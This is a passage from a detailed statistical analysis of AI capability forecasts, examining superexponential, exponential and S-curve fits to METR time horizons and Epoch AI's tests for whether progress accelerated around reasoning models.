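In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supplement to it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models extends METR's trend for the 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025.

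Of the two forecasters, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (faster than any exponential) and 10% to something slower. Jurkovic gave the same three options 50%, 40% and 10%. In their superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

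T · (1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

months. As n grows, this total approaches T/α, which is 45 months for T = 4.5 and α = 0.1. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, whereas an exponential with the same first doubling completes ten. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T)^(−p), with p = −ln 2/ln(1 − α)

H₀ is the starting horizon, and p is about 6.6 when α is 0.1. H₀ does not affect the date when the curve reaches infinity.

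Lifland and Jurkovic gave two arguments for the 10% but did not estimate it from data. They cited METR's finding that the doubling time had been about 3.5 months since the start of 2024, and acknowledged that this came from few data points (METR had only six). They also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

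### The critique and the reply

The best-known critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. METR's 80% trend had 11 points at the time. To show how little one could conclude from them, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters. One was the AI 2027 formula, which fitted best when each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before. The other had a growth rate that rises more gently. The two curves fitted almost equally well, but the first reached infinity by 2030, while the second gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

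The critique ends with six curves that one could defend by giving a reason to ignore some of the points. Their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder range from less than a year to ten years, or never. titotal endorsed none of them and agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to so few points.

Another objection was that the formula reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Even if AI could only do tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, the formula would still reach infinity after 45 months.

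The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The project holds that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so less capable AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it means that T and H₀ can't be set separately, although the original model allowed it.

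The project agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence, but it still concluded that it should have given the superexponential curve a probability above 45%, for two conceptual reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Second, long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress in those skills should extend the horizon by many doublings at once.

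The first argument shows at most that growth must eventually exceed an exponential, not that it will do so within the range of the forecast. The project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. The argument also depends on success rates staying above 80% however long the task is. If they keep falling as tasks get longer, the horizon remains finite, as Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted.

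Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections to errors that titotal and another critic had found, along with some smaller changes. One bug, in the part of the model that represents AI speeding up AI research, accounted for nine months of the shift. It had also made the superexponential curve miss METR's older points when titotal ran the model backwards. The corrected curve fits those points much better, which the project calls lucky because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

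### How the curve has fared

The table applies the growth rates of the AI 2027 model to METR's 50% horizon, which has more measurements. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon in February 2025 and leaves out any extra speed-up from AI doing AI research. All horizons are in hours.

| Date | Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
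| November 2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 23 | 56 | about 40 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2027 | 180 | 10,900 | |
| November 2028 | 960 | infinite | |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The model came out before the update, when both curves were lower, and METR had added new tasks.

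The measurements are far above METR's original trend of seven-month doublings, which would have reached about 7.5 hours in November 2026. They support AI 2027's prediction of faster growth, but they don't show that doublings are getting shorter. An exponential with the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November would have reached 52 hours by then, almost the same as AI 2027's superexponential curve. The two curves differ more from here on, because the AI 2027 formula now implies doublings of about two and a half months.

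Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that progress in 50% horizons is already well into the superexponential range. On software tasks with clear tests, an AI can keep trying and correcting itself, so a longer task need not be much harder than a short one.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model had, mainly because it represented AI research automation differently. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's revised task suite, three newly tested models and shorter estimates of the current doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months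 to 4.5 for Lifland and 4 for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve to their 50% horizons:

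h = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

C is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and m is the date of the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

They compared the two curves by mean squared error on the 15 horizons, measured in minutes. The error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

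Much of this difference comes from the choice of scale. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same whether a model's horizon is ten seconds or two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons in minutes and scored both curves in minutes. On that scale, an exponential that is wrong about GPT-2's horizon by a factor of ten would add almost nothing to its squared error, while a 25% error on GPT-5's adds over 1,000 squared minutes.

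Repeating both fits with METR's published horizons gives errors close to the paper's. About 96% of the exponential's squared error comes from the four newest models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), which all lie above the line. The exponential scored badly because recent progress had been faster than the long-run trend, so its poor score doesn't suggest a slowdown.

An exponential fitted to minutes, as the S-curve was, has a squared error of about 90. Fitting both curves the same way therefore removes most of the gap between 340 and 27. The rest comes from errors of up to 20 minutes on the newest models, whose horizons METR could measure only to within a factor of about two.

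On a logarithmic scale, the S-curve fits far worse than the exponential. It puts the first GPT-4's time horizon at 18 seconds, while METR measured about five minutes, and GPT-2's at about a ten-thousandth of a second, while METR measured about two seconds.

Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They say the comparison is unfair because the methods fit different quantities, that they scored the curves on the points used to fit them, and that their models have more parameters. They still consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say the data alone cannot rule out either view. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

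### The ceiling, and the models that passed it

The paper doesn't state the ceiling of its S-curve. With the inflection point fixed at its published date, the best fit levels off at about 207 minutes (roughly three and a half hours) and matches the paper's squared error of 27.

The next model to set a record already had an estimated horizon above the ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes. According to Cotra, this was the longest measured horizon in mid-January 2026, several weeks before the paper appeared. The estimate's 95% interval included the ceiling, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a lower limit of 318 minutes, well above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is more than ten times the ceiling.

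Adding one more model, Claude Opus 4.5, to the 15 makes the best-fitting ceiling increase without limit, so the S-curve becomes an exponential, even when errors are measured in minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model that gives a theoretical reason to expect a plateau. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. As the first curve levels off, the second drives growth, so the product can look exponential for years. In this model, without another breakthrough, growth ends soon after the last curve passes its inflection point. They estimated the two inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026.

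This model roughly matched METR's exponential until early July 2026, when the exponential, refitted to the same 15 models, reached a little under five hours. By then both components were past their midpoints, so each could at most double. That limits the model to about 19 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has also exceeded. Growth could still follow successive S-curves, because a new breakthrough can always add another component, but then the model no longer predicts when growth will stop.

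### Why early points cannot reveal a ceiling

Long before its inflection, an S-curve is almost exactly the exponential C·e^(−km)·e^(kt), where C is the ceiling, m is the inflection date, k is the early growth rate and t is time. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by one doubling time leaves C·e^(−km) unchanged, so both curves fit the early points almost equally well.

The S-curve lies below its early exponential by exactly the fraction h/C, its current value divided by its ceiling. It is 10% lower at 10% of the ceiling and half as high at the inflection. The record-setting models in METR's data typically miss their trend line by a factor of 1.4, so for a single model the slowdown would begin to stand out from the scatter only at about 30% of the ceiling. Several models in a row could reveal it a little earlier, provided their errors were independent. If the ceiling were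 100 times today's record, the curve would now be only 1% below the exponential, too little to detect in today's data.

AI 2027's second model had the same difficulty. It included a forecast for RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, on which the best AI score was about 0.6. When titotal fitted an S-curve without fixing its ceiling in advance, the curve implied that scores were already close to their maximum. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the forecast date by about half a year.

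titotal objected that the assumption decided the result, since a ceiling of 1.4 would mean that AI never reached the target score of 1.5. That is correct, but the free fit was clearly wrong too, because the best tenth of human attempts had scored above 1.22. Here the forecasters had information about the ceiling that the AI scores didn't contain. For time horizons, nobody has an equivalent measurement of the highest possible value.

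### Four shapes with nearly equal scores

The 2026 blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares several curves within one statistical model. It uses item response theory to estimate the AI models' abilities and their trend over time together, whereas METR does this in two stages. It also allows tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty for AI. Because ability is tied to the logarithm of the time tasks take people, a linear rise in ability over time means exponential growth in the time horizon.

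The author tried four shapes for the trend: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. The table shows when the expected 50% horizon reaches two thresholds. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
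| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Judging by the dates, the thresholds seem to be in calendar time, so a month is about 730 hours. The linear trend would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months earlier.

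The linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month time horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none includes the difference between curves.

The post compares the fits using a leave-one-out predictive score, which adds up the log probability that each curve gives to every result when fitted to all the others. Unlike an ordinary measure of fit, this score doesn't automatically improve with extra parameters. The four curves scored within about 6 points of each other. With 228 tasks and more than a dozen AI models, there are over 3,000 combinations, so the best curve gave each actual result only about 0.2% more probability on average than the worst.

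Calling the curves indistinguishable is reasonable despite the 6-point gap, because the evidence for the trend's shape comes from little more than a dozen models. The thousands of task results are not independent evidence about the trend, since a model that happens to be unusually good for its release date shifts all of its results together. If they were independent, the gap would count heavily against the trailing curve. It corresponds to about 12 units of AIC, the information criterion described earlier, and by Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb a curve that far behind has essentially no support.

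The usual version of this score also leaves out one task result at a time. The model's results on the other tasks are enough to estimate its ability, whichever trend is assumed, so the score is a weak test of how well a curve would predict the next model. Testing that would require leaving out all results from the newest models.

The post treats the human completion times as exact, and its author warns that this makes the intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler's later analysis suggests the effect is moderate, since including uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for METR's horizons by 14%.

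Whether growth looks exponential also depends on how one measures time horizons. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found, steady growth in ability would make the horizon grow unusually fast as models pass through that range. A forecaster could mistake this temporary speedup for a lasting acceleration, or mistake its end for a plateau.

### What METR's researchers said

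In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the post used only the newer version of the data, while METR had results going back to GPT-2. The researcher guessed that a linear trend or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When the author added the older models, the gap between the four curves shrank to about 3 points. None of the smooth curves fit well around a bend in the data shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

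Most of the discussion concerned a second claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second horizon is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post's model gives 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR's estimate is 15 minutes.

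The post originally stated that METR used the first definition. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the second, because it is fitted to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard. The author accepted that this statement was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, which also used the second definition but gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected the post had overestimated how much difficulty varies, because it treated rough guesses of human completion times as measurements.

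This dispute affects the level of the trend more than its shape. Switching between the two definitions moves the projected date of a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the linear trend and 10 months on the quadratic. Both shifts are smaller than the 31-month gap between the two curves.

### What a prior contributes

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to a hypothesis before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two curves after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under the first curve to its probability under the second. When that ratio is close to 1, the data barely change the odds.

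*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also fits a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, as the AI 2027 curve does. Fitting barely moved the estimated date from the prior, so any forecast from such a curve mostly reflects the assumption that went into it.

A small change in that assumption can matter a great deal. For the AI Futures Project's later model, Lifland estimated from personal experience of coding how much easier successive doublings become. Comparing hours with weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a 7% reduction leads to infinity after 64 months and a 30% reduction after 15. The project settled on a median of 8% and described these intuitions as weak evidence. (Its newer model measures doublings in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, instead of months.)

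Priors are still useful, because knowledge from outside the fitted points can be better evidence than the points themselves, as with the human scores on RE-Bench or the cost limits that made OpenAI's 2018 compute trend unsustainable. But a forecaster should state the prior separately and show how the result changes with another reasonable prior, so that others can tell how much of the forecast comes from data.

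### Averaging over curves

When the data can't single out a curve, a forecaster can average over several, as Burnham and Anderson advise. One way is to draw many forecasts from each curve's range, in proportion to that curve's weight, and pool them. The weights can come from predictive scores, a prior or both. The Bayesian post, for example, describes a forecaster who believes in superexponential growth and gives equal weight to the quadratic and the power law.

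Suppose instead that a forecaster gives equal weight to the linear and quadratic trends. The average date for a 125-year horizon is then about March 2031, with a 95% range from about autumn 2028 to mid-2033. The pooled forecasts have a standard deviation of about 18 months, compared with roughly 7 for the linear trend and 11 for the quadratic, based on their published intervals. Nearly three quarters of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the two trends' average dates.

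The average, March 2031, is a poor summary because it is later than most of the quadratic's forecasts and earlier than nearly all of the linear trend's. Showing the whole distribution, or both dates with their weights, is more informative.

A curve that levels off below the threshold gives no crossing date to average, but the forecaster can still report the probability of reaching the threshold by each date. With equal weights on the linear, quadratic and power-law trends, that probability passes 50% around the end of 2030. Adding the saturating curve with the same weight delays this by about a year and leaves a chance of roughly one in four that the horizon never reaches 125 years. That chance comes almost entirely from the weight on the saturating curve, because the data provide so little evidence about whether a distant ceiling exists.

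## Epoch AI's test of whether progress has accelerated

METR's trend covers only software tasks. Epoch AI has used a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to test whether AI progress has sped up. The index draws on well over a thousand benchmark scores, but its frontier trend depends on about two dozen record-setting models.

### How the index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress only while models score between its floor and its ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index, which links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. The method treats each score as

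score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it scores 73% on a benchmark with α = 1 and 98% on one with α = 4. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

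This method is close to item response theory, but it uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish.

After dropping models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used these to estimate 253 quantities: an ability for every model, and a difficulty and an α for every benchmark, apart from the two fixed values. That is about five scores per quantity, so each point on the index's chart is an uncertain estimate. The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because most models still score near the floor on them.

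The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the 2025 paper equals about 24 points on this scale.

### The frontier trend and a warning about ten points

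Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that had set a record since 2023. Ability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the public scale. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by about 15 points a year, which is within that interval when converted to the same scale.

The choice of period affects this estimate, as it did for OpenAI's compute trend. When the researchers added the few earlier models they had, the estimate fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, which barely overlaps the interval without them. A forecast made in September 2024 would also have been slightly too low for the following year. The researchers chose that date to make the test hard, because the first reasoning models, which solve problems step by step, came out that month.

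To make the index easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Scores on FrontierMath alone, a set of very hard mathematics problems, predicted it better, with an R² of 0.97.

The researchers warned against reading much into this, because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. If they split these models in the same way, the R² of 0.97 describes predictions for about four models. They had also looked at 38 benchmarks. Twenty had too few models in common with METR's data to test, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. Six of those 18 beat the index, but none of the six had more than 13 models. With 18 predictions on small samples, a few will probably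 look excellent by chance.

### Searching for a break

One way to test for an acceleration is to estimate its date from the data. In data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found 17 models that had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two straight lines that met at that date, then kept the date with the smallest squared error.

The two connected lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90% bootstrap interval for this ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The AIC was 5.2 lower for the two lines than for a single line, which Epoch AI converted into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the two lines.

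With only seventeen points, the small-sample correction (AICc) matters. It reduces the advantage over a single straight line from 5.2 units to 1.6, and the odds from 13.5 to about 2.2. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, the straight line still has substantial support.

Searching for the break date also weakens the evidence. The published AIC values imply that adding the break cut the sum of squared residuals by 42%. If Epoch AI had named 8 April 2024 in advance, an ordinary F-test would give about a 0.7% chance of an improvement this large without a real break. Counting the date as another fitted parameter raises that chance to about 3%. Both figures assume independent errors. If errors persist from one record to the next, as they do in a random walk, apparent breaks are more common.

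The 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending a few weeks before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September. This does not rule out reasoning models as the start of the acceleration, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break. If ability jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, connected lines would have to bend before the jump to get high enough after it.

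One of the 17 points may also have the wrong date. The analysis dated Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024 and gave it a score of 132. Epoch AI's newer data list two versions of this model, a May version with a score of 127 and a September version with a score of 133.

### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report published in April, compared more curves and judged them by their forecasts. It used four measures of ability:

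- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress | Fitted quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | constant rate | 2 |
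| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 4 |
| Piecewise line | constant rate, or one break if BIC favours it | 2 or 4 |
| Line with a logarithmic term | slowly rising rate | 3 |
| Quadratic | steadily rising rate | 3 |
| Power law | rate rises as a power of time | 4 |
| Exponential | rate itself grows exponentially | 3 |
| Hyperbola | reaches infinity at a finite date | 3 |

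On METR's measure, a straight line already means exponential growth in minutes, because Epoch AI took logarithms first.

Epoch AI also chose the data points in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a value for every day, either by holding the last record constant until the next one or by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. Daily values add no information, but they keep periods with many releases from counting more than periods with few.

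Epoch AI used expanding windows for scoring, starting with at least four or five points per curve. It calculated errors for the next point and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand that the six-month error would count most.

The last step tested whether the choice of best-performing curve depended on a few observations. Epoch AI dropped each point in turn, or each block of 10% of the days, and checked whether another curve then did better. Any curve that beat the original best in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. With 20 points or fewer, dropping a single influential model is enough to add a curve to that set. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

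Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The reasoning split did best across them. It showed a jump when reasoning models arrived, and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. But for each measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The Bayesian comparison of METR's data also left the shape of the trend uncertain.

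A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

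### How many independent forecasts there were

Expanding windows produce many forecasts from a short history, but the forecasts overlap. A six-month forecast made in June 2025 shares five months with one made in July. There are far fewer complete, non-overlapping six-month windows than forecasts.

| Measure | First cut-off | Non-overlapping six-month windows by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | 4 |
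| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | 3 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | 2 |

If two curves were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that either one would do better in all three of the index's windows.

The four measures also do not provide 12 independent tests. They cover the same months and many of the same models, and the mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI. A single strong release can therefore raise several measures at once.

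Another problem with the reasoning split is that held-out tests offer no protection when researchers think of a curve after seeing the held-out data, although they do penalise a curve that follows noise in the fitted data. No reasoning model had come out by June 2024, so nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models then. The fourth record-setting reasoning model, o3, came out exactly a year before the April report, so a line fitted to at least four points could have been tested on only two non-overlapping six-month windows.

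A stricter test would fix the curves first and score them only on models released later. Epoch AI's September 2026 data allow a small test of this kind, because two more models set records after the April report. The forecasts below use records set up to the report's publication, with scores from the September data.

| Model | Actual score | Line through reasoning models | Single line since 2023 |
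|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 159.4 | 158.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 161.1 | 160.2 |

The reasoning line was more accurate both times, but only by about one point, which is less than the typical scatter around that line. If the single line also includes GPT-3.5 from March 2022, its errors grow from 3.2 and 2.3 points to 5.3 and 4.6, so whether the two forecasts are close or far apart depends on one old model.

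### Whether reasoning models caused the break

In its September update, Epoch AI estimated growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models, fitted to 13 record-setting models, and 6 points a year for the others, fitted to 10. The next table repeats these fits and adds some that use fewer models. Its 95% intervals come from the ordinary formula, which treats the scores as exact and the errors as independent.

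| Record-setting models | Number | Points per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.7–9.1 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 9 | 10.8 | 9.7–11.8 |
| Reasoning, September 2024 to June 2026 | 13 | 14.2 | 12.8–15.6 |
| First four reasoning models | 4 | 15.6 | 3.2–28 |
| First five reasoning models | 5 | 14.4 | 7.6–21 |

The slow rate for non-reasoning models depends on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the next model in the group and accounts for 58% of the spread in release dates. Without GPT-4, non-reasoning models improved by 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models improved 1.3 times as fast, not 2.2 times.

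Dropping GPT-4 would be a mistake, because it was a real model and the top score barely rose for a year after it. Replacing it with GPT-3.5, which the April report included, again gives about 6 points a year, which supports the long-run rate. But progress was uneven. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4, and non-reasoning models gained 11 points over the following year.

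Some of the acceleration may therefore have started in early 2024, before reasoning models. The April 2024 break is consistent with that, but also with a jump in September, when the first reasoning models appeared. The two lines in Epoch AI's update are 4.7 points apart at that point, and they cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that requires the lines to meet would tend to put the break around February, even if nothing changed until September.

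The labels can't settle this question because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so they don't distinguish reasoning models from recent ones after that date. Epoch AI also says the split isn't clean, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

The 13 reasoning models are also not independent observations, because ten come from OpenAI and some are variants of one another, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

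Epoch AI's own prediction intervals are more complete because it refitted each line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index scores and added the scatter of individual models around the line. It used a t distribution to account for the small number of points. For a record-setting model on 1 January 2027, the reasoning line predicts a score of 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. This interval assumes the line stays straight, so it doesn't account for the possibility of another break like the one the analysis looked for.

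### How soon a real acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They made up a history in which ability grew steadily and then suddenly grew two, four or eight times as fast. After scoring the simulated models on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, they estimated the models' abilities from these scores as they would for real models. They then fitted two lines to the models that set records and reported an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by more than a fixed factor.

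When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference to the delay.

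The method also raised many false alarms, reporting an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the growth rate never changed. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Both the fast detection and the frequent false alarms probably occur because there are few data points just after a possible break, so the estimated slope varies widely and can easily exceed the threshold whether or not progress has sped up.

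Because the method has a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm would raise the odds of a real acceleration by a factor of only 2.6, even if the method caught every one. That would raise an initial estimate of 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just below the threshold of 2.

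The delay in months depends on how often models come out. One of the paper's examples simulates 600 models over ten years, or five a month, so a delay of two to three months corresponds to 10 to 15 releases. At that example's noise level, roughly a third of the models would set a record after the growth rate doubled, so detection would depend on about three to six record-setters.

Real releases set records less often than simulated ones. Epoch AI's September data contain 60 models from 2025, the same rate as in the simulation, but only seven of them set a record. Many of the others were small or cheap models that developers did not design to set records. Since September 2024, a model has set a new record about every 53 days, so three to six records would take roughly five to ten months.

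The data on reasoning models lead to a similar conclusion. A line fitted to the five record scores up to June 2024 has a 95% prediction interval of 124 to 134 for mid-September. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, so the first reasoning model was enough to show that something unusual had happened, but not that growth had become faster. With four reasoning models, the interval for their growth rate still included the old rate of 6.4 points a year. The fifth, o3-pro, came out in June 2025 and raised the lower limit to 7.6. Detecting the faster growth therefore took five record-setting models and nine months, and would take longer after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate.

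These calculations use scores from September 2026, which are based on more benchmarks than forecasters had in 2024 and 2025. With the data available then, a forecaster would probably have needed more models.

### Predicting from models that are too old

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) shows how errors grow with distance when the number of reference points stays about the same. The study tests whether one can estimate a new model's ability from how it solves easy problems that all good models can solve. In the most accurate method, an AI judge reads two correct solutions to the same problem and guesses which one came from the stronger model. The researchers calibrate the judge's guesses on seven or eight reference models of known ability, then compare the new model with them.

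For science questions, the researchers used progressively older reference models to predict the abilities of eight models from early 2026. They measured ability on an item response theory scale, using harder questions that they never showed the judge.

| Reference models | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 10.39 | 3.2 |

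The study's overall estimates put the average model from early 2026 about 3.2 units higher in ability than the average model from 2023. With the 2023 reference models, the method was therefore about as inaccurate as assuming no improvement since then. The study had eight science reference models from 2023, so the failure was not due to a smaller sample.

In another test, the researchers kept the reference models fixed and predicted older and newer models. The squared error rose from 0.14 for models one half-year period away to 0.59 for models two periods away, with no clear difference between the two directions. This shows that the problem was distance in time in general, and not only that newer models are stronger.

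These results come from science questions and AI judges, not a curve fitted over time, so the numbers don't apply to trend forecasts, but they show the same weakness at a break. When the researchers used reference models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of models from early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

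Giving the judge more problems for the same models improved some predictions but made others worse, because a consistent bias doesn't average out. In early 2025, the method lacked a reasoning model to use as a reference, and no number of additional non-reasoning models could have replaced it.

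## Trends announced after about a year of data

Epoch AI had more than three years of data on record-setting models when it tested for acceleration. Other trends have been announced after a year of data or less, and AI companies have begun to use such trends to judge whether development is moving too fast.

### Efficiency in choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU. The main score, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given result with the time the best human expert on that task needed. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing time as the expert.

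Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models on eight tasks, usually with six attempts at each, and fitted the trend to the 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. They tested a break in the trend at each release date that left at least three models on either side. The best-fitting break was on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

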